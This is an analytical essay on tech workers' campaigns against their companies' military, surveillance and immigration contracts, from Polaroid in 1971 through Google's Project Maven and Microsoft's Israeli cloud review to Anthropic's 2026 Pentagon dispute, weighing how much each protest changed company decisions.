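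Hunter still worked at Polaroid when she and Williams testified against it at a United Nations committee on apartheid in early February 1971. Protesters took the stage before a lecture by Land at a physicists' conference in New York, and he called them liars who wanted a bloodbath in South Africa. On 9 February Polaroid warned all employees that it could dismiss anyone who publicly supported the boycott. The next day it suspended Hunter and Clyde Walton, who worked in sales, and two weeks later it fired them, according to *Polaroid Fires Workers* (Rubenzahl, 1971), an article in a radical scientists' magazine. Polaroid had no union, so the two could appeal only to the company's own officers.

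Edgerly's *Polaroid Officials Suspend Blacks Leading Boycott* quotes the suspension letters, in which Polaroid accused the pair of a campaign "calculated to damage the well-being" of a company that thousands of employees and stockholders depended on. The charge was not absurd, since a boycott aims to reduce an employer's sales. But the dismissals let the company run its experiment without its most determined critics on the payroll.

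The organisers did not clearly speak for the workforce either. Dissent's admiring account says they were never more than a handful of employees, at a company with over 10,000 American workers. Ten other employees defended Polaroid in the magazine Physics Today, writing that nobody had ever taken a passbook photograph with the ID-2. By their count, Polaroid had sold 65 of the systems in South Africa, 13 of them to the military. They also reported that a company inquiry had found that about a tenth of passbook photographs were on Polaroid film, taken with other cameras.

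Jelonnek could not find any passbooks in the ID-2's format, and concludes that nobody has shown the government used the ID-2 on a large scale. The organisers' best-known accusation was therefore weaker than their flyers suggested. But even the figures given by Polaroid's defenders support the organisers' broader complaint that the company's products helped to run the passbook system.

### Why Polaroid withdrew in 1977

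The experiment depended on a promise that the distributor, Frank & Hirsch, broke. Indrus Naidoo, a Frank & Hirsch employee, arranged for a copy of a delivery note to reach the United States in October 1975. The note recorded a shipment of Polaroid film for the government office that administered passbooks. Southern Africa, the activists' magazine, reported that Naidoo's information went first to an American anti-apartheid group, and that Robert Lenzner of The Boston Globe published the story in November 1977.

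Polaroid sent investigators, who confirmed that the distributor had been billing the government through a Johannesburg pharmacy and delivering the goods in unmarked cartons. On 21 November 1977 Polaroid cut its business ties with South Africa. It was the first major American firm to leave for political reasons, according to the public broadcaster GBH. Some of its products might still have reached the country through distributors elsewhere, because Polaroid had not told them to stop supplying it.

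Polaroid withdrew seven years after the rally, so the staff protest alone cannot explain the decision. The company acted within weeks of the Globe's story. The South African authorities had also just banned the organisation through which Polaroid supported black education, and the death in custody of the activist Steve Biko had drawn attention to the country. Leaving cost Polaroid little, since its South African sales were less than $5 million a year, while its worldwide sales had exceeded $500 million as early as 1969.

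But the protest had led to the promise not to sell to the government. Without that promise, a box of film for the passbook office would have been an ordinary sale, and the delivery note would not have embarrassed anyone. The evidence came from a worker at the distributor. Polaroid's employee committee had recommended a restriction without any effective way to check that the distributor obeyed it.

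The experiment had more influence than its results justified. *The World Is Watching* (2006), a history of the episode, argues that it led other American companies to question their presence in South Africa. The experiment also inspired the Sullivan Principles of 1977, a voluntary code under which companies would treat workers there as they would treat workers at home. Leon Sullivan, the minister who wrote the code, abandoned it ten years later and called for a total boycott.

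### Lucas Aerospace and the missile-defence pledge

Workers at Lucas Aerospace, a British manufacturer, proposed new products for the company to make, which went further than asking it to drop a customer. About half of the company's output went to military contracts, and in 1974 it announced job cuts. A committee of shop stewards, the workers' elected union representatives, wrote to 180 outside organisations for ideas and got three replies. It then sent questionnaires to the workforce, which suggested 150 products. In January 1976 the committee published a plan that included wind turbines, heat pumps, a hybrid engine for vehicles and more kidney dialysis machines. MayDay Rooms' *Lucas Plan* tells this history in the words of Brian Salisbury, a former member of the committee.

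The committee said it represented all 13,000 manual and office staff, according to International Socialism. That gave it a much better claim to speak for employees than the handful at Polaroid had. The unions and the Labour government supported it in principle, but management rejected the plan and said it would stick to aerospace work. Salisbury blames the government and the unions for failing to press the company, and observes that hybrid engines and wind turbines later became ordinary products. That suggests the workers had good technical judgement, though it doesn't show that Lucas could have made the products profitably in 1976.

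The workers also had little leverage over the company. It wanted to cut jobs, so workers who quit would have saved it redundancy payments. A strike could have cost it more, but would not have provided the money to develop and sell 150 new products.

In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for a shield against nuclear missiles, and its managers offered money to university laboratories. In 1985 physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began collecting signatures for a pledge neither to seek nor to accept the funds. By May 1986 the organisers counted about 6,500 signatures from professors, researchers and graduate students, and said the signatories included more than half of the professors in the country's twenty leading physics departments.

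Professors could sign the pledge without asking a dean or an employer, because they chose which grants to apply for. The pledge amounted to thousands of individual opt-outs, which kept the signers out of the programme but did not stop it. Other researchers applied for the money, and the United States had spent around $30 billion by 1993, when the Clinton administration renamed the programme and cut back its aims. Congress often gave Reagan less than he requested. Cost, doubts about the technology and arms-control treaties contributed to that, and the scientists' opposition may have too.

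### How Google joined Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. The department wanted software to recognise 38 classes of object in the footage, such as vehicles and people, initially for the campaign against Islamic State. That September, Google agreed to supply AI for the work as a subcontractor to a smaller firm, ECS Federal, so Google's name did not appear on the main contract.

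Google's leaders expected the deal to cause trouble. In emails that The New York Times and The Intercept published in May 2018, Fei-Fei Li, the chief AI scientist of Google's cloud business, urged colleagues to avoid any mention of AI when they announced it. A sales executive wrote that the deal was worth $25 million to $30 million, of which Google would get $15 million over 18 months. She expected the programme's total budget, which Google might have had to share, to grow to $250 million a year. Press reports often mistook that figure for Google's expected income.

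Diane Greene, the head of the cloud business, had told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million. Even at $15 million, it came to about $10 million a year, less than 0.01 per cent of the parent company's revenue. It was valuable mainly because it might lead to more work, including larger Pentagon cloud contracts.

Early in 2018, nine engineers in Google's cloud business refused to build a security feature that the company needed for some military contracts. The feature, called an air gap, physically separates a customer's computers from other networks, and government agencies require it for some sensitive work. Bloomberg reported in June that Urs Hölzle, a senior executive, had told the engineers that Google would postpone the feature. Their refusal therefore delayed part of Google's military plans before most of their colleagues had heard of Maven. The engineers could cause this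 delay because they were responsible for the work and hard to replace at short notice, but they could not prevent someone else from building the feature later.

### From the letter to the decision not to renew

News of Maven spread inside Google in February and early March through Liz Fong-Jones's blog post and staff mailing lists. Gizmodo made it public on 6 March. Google replied that the software flagged images for people to review and was for "non-offensive uses only". Critics among the staff objected that a person could still use the flagged images to choose a target.

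In early April The New York Times published the staff's letter to Pichai, which more than 3,100 employees had signed. It began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." The signatories asked Pichai to cancel the project immediately and to publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. By mid-May the letter had about 4,000 signatures, and Gizmodo reported that around a dozen employees had resigned over the contract.

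Google consulted its staff about the project. On 11 April Greene debated it with Meredith Whittaker, a researcher who was helping to organise the opposition, and Vint Cerf, a Google vice-president and one of the designers of the internet. They held the debate three times that day so that offices in different time zones could watch. Google's leaders also promised principles for military work. Outside the company, hundreds of academics signed an open letter supporting the protesters.

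On 1 June, days after newspapers published the emails about the contract's value, Greene told staff that Google would not seek another Maven contract when the current one ended in March 2019. According to Gizmodo, she said the backlash had been terrible for the company and that Google had taken the work when it was pursuing military business more aggressively.

### The AI Principles

Pichai published the AI Principles on 7 June 2018. They set out seven general aims, such as avoiding unfair bias and testing systems for safety, and four kinds of AI application that Google would not pursue.

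| Google would not pursue | What the wording still allowed |
|---|---|
| Technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm | Projects with a material risk of harm, if Google believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks and added safety constraints |
| Weapons, and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" | Military technology with another main purpose, or with only an indirect link to injury |
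| Technologies that gather or use information for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms | Surveillance within those norms, which the principles did not list |
| Technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights | Technologies with a lawful purpose that a customer might misuse |

Pichai added that Google would keep working with governments and armed forces in other areas, including cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

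The text did not clearly forbid Maven, because the main purpose of software that labels objects in video is arguably analysis rather than injury. A Google representative nevertheless told The Verge that the company would not have taken the project if the principles had existed earlier. That was a judgement by Google's leaders, and different leaders could have interpreted the same sentence the other way.

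The principles were also much narrower than the policy the employees had requested. They applied only to AI, and they ruled out weapons but not warfare in general. They gave staff no vote and no right to appeal decisions. Because Google had adopted the principles on its own authority, it could change them the same way, and in 2025 it removed the ban on weapons.

### Did the employees win?

The employees had asked Google to cancel Maven immediately and to renounce warfare technology, and they got part of each demand. Google declined to continue Maven after the contract ended, and it published red lines that included weapons. This was a lot for a campaign of about three months by a small minority of the staff, and more than Polaroid's employees had obtained in their first year.

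The protests, or the publicity they created, very probably changed Google's decision on Project Maven. Google's sales staff had been planning for growth in September 2017, and there is no sign that the company planned to leave before the protests. Greene's own explanation also points to the backlash.

It is much less clear which part of the backlash mattered. The letter, the resignations, the press coverage and the academics' protest all happened within about three months, and the leaked emails came out just before Greene's announcement. They also depended on each other, since journalists had a story largely because employees talked to them. Greene may have feared losing engineers, embarrassing the company in front of consumers, or both. The dozen resignations alone were too few to threaten Google, but executives could not know how many of the other signatories would follow, or how many AI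 researchers would turn down job offers.

The timing also cannot show how much Google's leaders were willing to give up. They lost a small contract and a chance of larger ones, and Li's email suggests that some of them were already nervous about the contract. Eight years later, Google made an agreement on classified work despite staff objections.

### What became of Maven

Google kept working on Maven until the contract ran out. In March 2019 The Intercept reported on an internal email from Kent Walker, one of Google's most senior executives. He wrote that another technology company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud computing service, but not on its AI services. This met the objection to Google's AI analysing drone footage, but not the objection some employees might have to Google helping the project at all.

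Business Insider reported in December 2019 that Palantir had taken over a large part of the work. Maven grew from a tool for labelling video into a system that combines many kinds of intelligence and helps officers select targets. In February 2024 an official of the US military command for the Middle East told Bloomberg that Maven had helped identify targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month. Any delay Google's departure caused was over by then. In May 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a contract for the system worth up to $480 million, and a year later it raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion.

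## Campaigns and company responses, 2018 to 2025

On 8 October 2018, four months after Pichai published the AI Principles, Google announced that it would not bid for JEDI, the Pentagon's ten-year cloud contract. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*, Google said that it could not be sure the work would align with the principles and that parts of the contract required government certifications it did not have. Google also objected to the Pentagon's plan to choose a single supplier. The company would have bid for parts of the work if several suppliers could have shared it, according to Android Central's *Google withdraws its bid for Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract*.

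The commercial reasons alone may have been enough for Google to withdraw. *Google Withdraws Plans to Bid for DoD's JEDI Cloud Contract* (Edwards, 2018) reported that a Google executive said that week that the company was "heavily pursuing" government contracts open to several cloud suppliers. In December 2022 Google accepted a share of JEDI's successor, worth up to $9 billion, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, so its staff had not persuaded it to stay out of the Pentagon's cloud computing. They may still have contributed to the withdrawal, because Google wrote the principles in response to the Maven protest. The nine engineers' refusal to build an air gap may also have contributed, though Google did not link it to the missing certifications.

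Employees at Google and other companies ran many more campaigns over the next seven years. The table compares eight of them. The signature counts come from organisers or the press, and some were recorded in the first days of a petition.

| Campaign | Demand | Signatories | Management's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, immigration enforcement, June 2018 | Cancel the contract with ICE | More than 100 at first | The work is email, calendars and documents, not family separation | Microsoft kept the contract |
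| Amazon, facial recognition, June 2018 | Stop selling it to police; stop serving Palantir | About 450 | Executives defended sales to police | Amazon paused police use in June 2020 |
| Microsoft, JEDI, October 2018 | Do not bid | Anonymous letter | The military should have the best technology Microsoft makes | Microsoft won the contract in 2019; the Pentagon cancelled it in 2021 |
| Clarifai, Project Maven, January 2019 | Rule out autonomous weapons; tell staff who the customers are | A group of employees | The technology will probably reach such weapons | Clarifai kept the work; the letter's author resigned |
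| Microsoft, Army headsets, February 2019 | Cancel the contract; stop all weapons work; appoint an outside ethics board | More than 250 | Microsoft will not withhold technology from elected governments | Microsoft kept the contract |
| Google, border agencies, August 2019 | Refuse all work for them until abuses stop | More than 800 in two days | No immediate reply | The border agency later obtained Google's AI through a contractor |
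| Google and Amazon, Project Nimbus, October 2021 | Leave the contract; cut ties with the Israeli military | More than 90 at Google and 300 at Amazon | Google: the work is not aimed at weapons or intelligence | Both kept the contract; Google fired more than 50 people in 2024 |
| Microsoft, Israeli military, 2024 to 2025 | End the sale of cloud and AI services to Israel | "Thousands", according to one organiser | A first review found no evidence of harm | Microsoft withdrew some services from one unit |

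### Petitions at Microsoft, Amazon and Google

The Microsoft petition against ICE circulated while the United States was separating migrant children from their parents at the Mexican border. *At Amazon, Google, and More, Big Tech Employees Are Speaking Out* (Maldonado, 2019) reports that the chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied that Microsoft was not contributing to the separations and only supported the agency's email, calendar and document systems. His reply addressed employees who feared a particular use of their software, but not those who rejected ICE as a client. Salesforce responded to staff protests against a border-agency contract by setting up an ethics office.

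Amazon employees wrote to Jeff Bezos, the founder and chief executive, asking the company to stop selling its facial recognition software, Rekognition, to police and to stop providing cloud services to Palantir. About 450 had signed by October 2018, according to an anonymous employee writing on Medium. At a conference that month, Bezos said the country would be in trouble if big technology companies turned their backs on the Defense Department.

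Amazon stopped offering Rekognition to police in June 2020, during the protests over George Floyd's murder and two days after IBM said it was leaving the facial recognition business. Amazon announced a one-year pause, then extended it indefinitely. Its employees had petitioned against sales to police two years earlier, but civil liberties groups had also objected then, and researchers had since found that the software made more mistakes with darker-skinned women. The petition probably played a small part at most.

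In February 2019, Microsoft employees called on the company to cancel a $479 million contract to adapt its HoloLens headset, which overlays digital images on the wearer's view, for the US Army. More than 50 people signed their letter on the first day, according to *Microsoft workers protest use of HoloLens headsets for war* (O'Brien, 2019), and the count soon passed 250. Their demands included an external ethics board with the power to enforce a ban on weapons work (Auganix, *Microsoft employees call on company to end $479 million IVAS contract*, 2019). BuzzFeed News' *Microsoft Employees Are Demanding The Company Cancel Its HoloLens Contract* reported that the signatories did not think Microsoft's existing internal AI ethics review was robust enough to prevent weapons development.

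Many of the engineers had worked on HoloLens before the Army contract existed. The signatories rejected Microsoft's offer to help objectors move to other teams because people can't choose to avoid work if they don't know what it is for. Engineers who move also can't take back work they have already finished.

Nadella refused to cancel the HoloLens contract. *Microsoft Responds to HoloLens Military Training Concerns* (Tom's Hardware, 2019) reported that he told CNN Microsoft had made "a principled decision" not to withhold technology from institutions that democracies elect to protect their freedoms. He added that this was not about what 50, 100 or even 100,000 people in a company wanted. In 2021 Microsoft won a production contract worth up to $21.9 billion, but soldiers who tested the headsets complained of nausea and headaches. In 2025 Microsoft handed the programme to Anduril, Palmer Luckey's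 company.

The Google petition in August 2019 came before any known contract. US Customs and Border Protection was looking for cloud suppliers, and the organisers wanted Google to promise not to bid. They had 70 signatures when they announced the petition (De Vynck, 2019, *Google Employees Demand That the Company Avoids Working for U.S. Border Agencies*). Two days later they had more than 800, but bids had closed on 1 August and it was unclear whether Google had expressed interest (Fortune, 2019, *Google Employees Call For Pledge Not to Work With ICE*). In October 2020 The Intercept found a federal document showing that the border agency would use Google's AI through a contractor, in a programme that included Anduril's surveillance towers.

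None of these petitions got a company to cancel a contract within a year, though the Maven protest arguably had. Part of the reason is the number of people who signed. The 250 signatories of the headset letter were less than 0.2% of Microsoft's workforce, while about 4% of Google's had signed the first Maven letter. Company leaders' positions also differed, as some Google executives were uneasy about Maven before the protest began, whereas Microsoft had publicly promised, four months before the headset letter, to supply the armed forces. Cancelling the headset contract would have broken that promise to a customer of about forty years.

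### A letter to Clarifai's founder

Clarifai, a New York start-up, made image-recognition software that helped websites find nudity and doctors spot diseases. Its founder and chief executive, Matt Zeiler, took a contract for Project Maven that was reportedly worth millions of dollars. *When Technology Can Be Used to Build Weapons*, an NPR report carried by KQED, describes the first people on the project working in a windowless room with covered glass doors. Zeiler said he briefed everyone before they wrote any code, but one of those first workers told NPR anonymously that many in the room were not entirely clear what the software was for. Other staff learned about the project piece by piece over the following months. Zeiler defended it in a blog post in June 2018.

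Liz O'Sullivan had joined Clarifai in 2017, and part of her job was explaining its product to customers. On the night of 16 January 2019 she sent Zeiler a letter on behalf of a group of employees and copied the whole staff. The letter was three pages long, according to Nobel Women's Initiative's *I was ready to risk it all*. She asked whether weapons makers would use the technology, whether Zeiler would tell staff who the customers were, and whether Clarifai would vet what customers did with it. According to UNC Alumni's *Sounding an Alarm About AI*, she also asked whether any private company could know that its software for recognising objects in aerial photographs would not guide a drone that kills without a human decision.

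She also wanted Zeiler to sign a public pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, as she recounted in the ACLU's *I Quit My Job to Protest My Company's Work* (2019). If he had agreed to everything she wanted, staff would have gained information, a review of customers and a public commitment against such weapons, but Zeiler would still have decided which clients to accept.

Zeiler answered at a staff meeting about a week later. O'Sullivan wrote that he was "totally willing" to sell autonomous weapons technology to the US government. Zeiler gave NPR a milder version, saying that Clarifai would not build missiles but that he expected its technology to end up in autonomous weapons through the Defense Department and its contractors. He argued that countries such as China were already developing them and that more accurate weapons would spare soldiers and civilians. O'Sullivan resigned the day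 after the meeting.

Most of this account comes from O'Sullivan, but Zeiler confirmed the substance of his answer. As a founder running the company, he could answer within days, and he was franker than Google was in its first public answer about Maven. His answer gave O'Sullivan the information she needed to decide whether to stay, but it did not change the company's position on the client.

O'Sullivan had little leverage. NPR called the contract a big break for Clarifai, so losing it would have hurt the start-up far more than losing Maven hurt Google. Plenty of her colleagues were comfortable with the project, and some minded the secrecy more than the military use. Her departure removed a critic and left Zeiler with people willing to do the work. She had thought she might never work in technology again, but she went on to co-found a company that monitors AI systems. She told Maldonado that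 workers in the industry have a lot of power but executives have more, and that legislation and regulation are the best way to change things.

### Google dismisses organisers

Google became less tolerant of internal dissent in 2019. In August it issued guidelines against disrupting the working day with arguments about politics. In November it fired four employees, Laurence Berland, Paul Duke, Rebecca Rivers and Sophie Waldman. Rivers had helped with the border-agency petition. Google told staff in a memo that the four had systematically searched for colleagues' documents and work outside their own jobs, and that some had passed information on. The four replied that Google had always encouraged staff to read widely in its internal files and was really punishing them for organising.

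In December Google fired Kathryn Spiers, a security engineer who had written a browser notice reminding colleagues of their right to organise. The notice appeared when they visited the website of a consultancy known for helping employers resist unions. Google said she had misused a security tool. Officials of the US labour board later took up some of these cases.

Google employees had few ways to find out about a contract before journalists did, other than browsing colleagues' files. Once they could be fired for reading the wrong document, their objections were more likely to come after the contract was signed. A company can have good reasons to stop this browsing, such as protecting customers' secrets.

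### Project Nimbus and the 2024 dismissals

Project Nimbus was a $1.2 billion contract for Google and Amazon to provide cloud and AI services to the Israeli government. In October 2021, employees of both companies published an anonymous letter in The Guardian calling on their employers to withdraw. The campaign, No Tech for Apartheid, continued for years. Google said Nimbus served government ministries on its ordinary commercial cloud and was not directed at highly sensitive, classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence services.

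In December 2024 The New York Times reported that Google's lawyers had warned before the deal that the company's services could be linked to human rights violations, including in the West Bank. So the executives who signed already had the warning that employees might have given them. They also accepted the clause against shutting the service down, which made it much harder to give in to any later protest.

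On 16 April 2024, protesters occupied parts of Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, including the office of the head of its cloud business. Police arrested nine people. Google fired 28 employees the next day and more than 50 in all, according to *Microsoft fires employees who organized vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza* (O'Brien, 2024). Google said the protesters had physically impeded colleagues and kept them out of company premises. No Tech for Apartheid said that Google had also fired people who took no direct part in the sit-ins. Google replied that it had checked and that everyone it fired was personally involved in disruption. In a memo that week, Pichai told staff that Google was a business and not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics".

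Google debated Maven openly with its staff in 2018. Comparing that with its response to the Nimbus protests exaggerates the change somewhat, because the Maven protesters wrote letters, while the Nimbus protesters occupied an executive's office. But Google did not change course after the 2021 letter on Nimbus either, before any sit-ins had taken place.

### Google drops its weapons exclusion

On 4 February 2025 Google removed from its AI Principles the whole list of applications it would not pursue, which included weapons. In a blog post about the new version, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that countries were competing to lead in it, and that democracies should win. They concluded that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national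 security".

Google replaced the four exclusions with a promise of human oversight, due diligence and feedback to align its AI with social responsibility and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It also promised to develop AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. An employee who considers a project a weapon can no longer argue that Google has ruled weapons out, and instead has to argue that executives, who usually know more about the contract, have misjudged the benefits and risks.

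Parul Koul, a Google engineer and president of the Alphabet Workers Union, told WIRED that Google had dropped the commitment without input from its employees. The original principles did not require Google to consult employees.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft employees in a group called No Azure for Apartheid, after the company's cloud service, campaigned against Microsoft's sales to Israel during the war in Gaza. On 24 October 2024 two members, Abdo Mohamed and Hossam Nasr, held a lunchtime vigil at the headquarters in Redmond, Washington, for Palestinians killed in the war. Microsoft fired both by telephone that evening. It told the Associated Press only that it had acted "in accordance with internal policy" and wanted to maintain a respectful workplace. The two men said the vigil resembled charity events the company allowed. Nasr said it was also meant to draw attention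 to the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's technology. Mohamed, an Egyptian citizen, had two months to find a new employer to sponsor his visa.

The Associated Press and The Guardian published investigations of the Israeli military's use of Azure and AI early in 2025, and protesters interrupted company events that spring. On 15 May Microsoft (2025) announced the results of a review it had begun after hearing concerns from employees and the public. Microsoft staff and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. They found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza. The review did not cover what customers did with Microsoft's software on their own servers, because the company could not see it.

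On 6 August The Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, published much more specific allegations that Unit 8200, an Israeli military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, mostly in the Netherlands. The journalists relied on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. Three intelligence sources said that officers had used the recordings to plan air strikes in Gaza, and others said that the system had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* also reported that in 2023 Microsoft expected the partnership to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. Microsoft denied knowing that the unit was using its cloud for surveillance of civilians, and the Israeli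 military denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data.

Nine days later Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the story and had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. Microsoft's standard terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Smith explained in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers had looked only at the company's own records, such as accounts and emails, and not at the customer's data.

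In between, the protests had become more confrontational. Police arrested 20 people at an encampment on the Redmond campus, and on 26 August seven protesters occupied Smith's office. Smith said that two of the seven were current employees, and that the protesters had blocked the entrance and hidden phones under furniture as listening devices, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft president Brad Smith reclaims his office*. Microsoft fired those two, Anna Hattle and Riki Fameli, for what it called serious breaches of its policies, including an unlawful break-in. It also fired Nisreen Jaradat and Julius Shan, who had joined the encampment, and said the demonstrations had "created significant safety concerns", Dawn reported. Fameli called the sit-in "a direct response to their drastic inaction". The group disputed parts of Microsoft's account.

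### Staff, journalists and investors

The journalists deserve most of the credit for the cut-off. Months of staff protest had led to a review that found nothing, but one detailed article led Microsoft to act within seven weeks. Smith thanked The Guardian and acknowledged that its sources had information Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments to customers. The encampment and the sit-in can't have caused the second review, because Microsoft announced it before they happened.

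Employees still contributed, at least indirectly. Microsoft named their concerns as one reason for the first review, and the company's denial in May made the August article more damaging. Some of the people who gave the journalists documents or interviews were from Microsoft. A leak had been decisive in the Polaroid case too. But leaking carries serious legal risk for employees, and a company can hardly offer it as a form of staff participation.

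Investors mattered less to the decision in September. In July, sixty investors who together held $80 million of shares, about 0.002% of the company, had asked Microsoft to review how it monitors misuse by customers. In December, a proposal for a report on Microsoft's human rights checks won 26.34% of the votes, according to Microsoft. That is a lot for a first attempt, but the vote came after the cut-off. It may have had more effect on the reforms that followed.

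All three groups depended on the terms of Microsoft's contract, which let it disable services when a customer broke the rules. Microsoft had also bid for Project Nimbus, and GeekWire reported that it lost because it would not accept all of Israel's demands. If similar evidence had emerged about Nimbus, Google and Amazon would have found it much harder to act on it.

The decision fell well short of what the staff campaign wanted. Microsoft kept selling software, cloud services and AI to the ministry, and Smith said that its cybersecurity work for Israel would continue. Unit 8200 also appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, weeks before Microsoft acted, so cutting off the unit's access probably did not stop the surveillance. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that the unit planned to transfer the recordings to Amazon's cloud, according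 to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*.

### Microsoft's channel for staff concerns

In November 2025 Smith announced that Microsoft had added a category called Trusted Technology Review to the Integrity Portal, the internal website where employees already reported workplace misconduct and security problems. Employees can use the new category to report practices in developing and deploying technology that may violate the company's policies. Reports can be anonymous, and the company's rule against retaliation applies. A team follows up and sends cases to other departments where needed. Smith also promised to strengthen the human rights review that some deals go through before signing.

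Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, added plans for more staff training, periodic reviews of its policies on national security work, and a closer review of how it handles employees' security clearances outside the United States. The last item could matter a good deal, because an employee with a foreign clearance may know what a customer is doing and be forbidden to tell the employer. A month before the summary appeared, the head of Microsoft Israel left after the company investigated the subsidiary's dealings with the defence ministry, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* notes that the summary omits the departures at Microsoft Israel. No Azure for Apartheid called the investigation a sham.

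The new channel could help with the problem that the first review exposed, but only if someone at Microsoft knows about a misuse and headquarters doesn't. IPJC (2026), a religious group that campaigns on corporate conduct, argued in a new shareholder proposal that Microsoft's own checks had missed the surveillance and might be missing other cases.

The channel also covers only possible breaches of existing policy. An engineer who has evidence that a customer is spying on civilians can report it, and managers then decide what to do. An engineer who thinks Microsoft should not serve a particular army at all has no breach to report. Neither engineer has a say in whether Microsoft renews the contract.

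## The 2026 disputes over military and immigration contracts

In January 2026 federal immigration officers shot and killed Renée Good and Alex Pretti in Minneapolis. By the end of the month more than 450 employees of Google, Meta, OpenAI, Amazon, Salesforce and other technology companies had signed an open letter to their chief executives. They wanted the executives to cancel their companies' contracts with ICE, publicly condemn the agency's violence, and press the White House to pull the agency out of American cities.

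In February, Google employees petitioned the company to cut its ties with the Department of Homeland Security, disclose its dealings with the department and answer questions about them at a live session. They reportedly also asked for a role in vetting government contracts. That demand went further than the others because it covered contracts Google had not yet signed. Its value would have depended on which contracts employees could review and whether they could block them or only comment. ICE gets Google's cloud services through other firms such as ITC Federal, according to *Why I left Google DeepMind*, so a panel that reviewed only Google's direct sales to the government might have missed those arrangements.

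Google answered that the immigration agencies were using ordinary, commercially available cloud services. In 2018 Microsoft had said much the same about ICE's email and calendars. Alex Turner, the essay's author, replied that the problem was serving ICE at all, whether or not Google had built anything special for it. In February he wrote to Sundar Pichai, Demis Hassabis and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google's cloud business. He said he did not object to working with a lawful administration of either party, but that ICE had gone well beyond its legal mandate. None of them replied, and by his account Google ignored the petition too.

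### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The company loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept prohibitions on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a court's account of the dispute. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei and gave him three days to accept the term.

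Anthropic and the Pentagon differed over conduct that the law allows. The Pentagon said it had no interest in spying on Americans illegally or in weapons that operate without human involvement. But legal experts told Nolan that American agencies can buy personal data from commercial brokers and feed it to an AI system, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance. Anthropic's prohibition would rule out this practice, which "any lawful use" would permit. On weapons, Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets on their own. The Pentagon held that a supplier should not dictate how the armed forces operate.

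Hegseth threatened to cancel the contract, to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and to force it to supply its model, Claude, under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. The last two threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated Claude as a danger to the armed forces and the other treated it as essential to them. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered that its products be removed within 180 days. Turner writes that Hegseth had first claimed military contractors must stop using Claude even in their other work, but he backed down.

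Amodei made this decision, and there is no sign that staff pressured him or that anyone at the company had to persuade him. He had defended the same limits for weeks. He may still have expected trouble from employees if he had agreed, because many of them joined Anthropic to work on AI safety.

### The court cases

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two legal powers to designate it a supply-chain risk. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reported. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had ample support for concluding that keeping Claude in its information systems was a national-security risk.

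On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided when he wrote on 20 November, so the September ruling still stood.

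Anthropic told the court that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If the ruling stands, employees at other companies who want their employer to refuse such demands will have to threaten it with a loss large enough to outweigh that risk.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

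Employees of Anthropic's competitors organised to support it before the deadline passed. In an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", staff at Google and OpenAI asked their leaders to put aside their differences and keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. The signatories thought the Pentagon was trying to make each company afraid that the other would give in, and that this would work only while nobody knew where the others stood.

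On 27 February, the day of the deadline, the letter had more than 300 signatures from Google and more than 60 from OpenAI. By 2 March it had nearly 900, about 800 from Google and about 100 from OpenAI.

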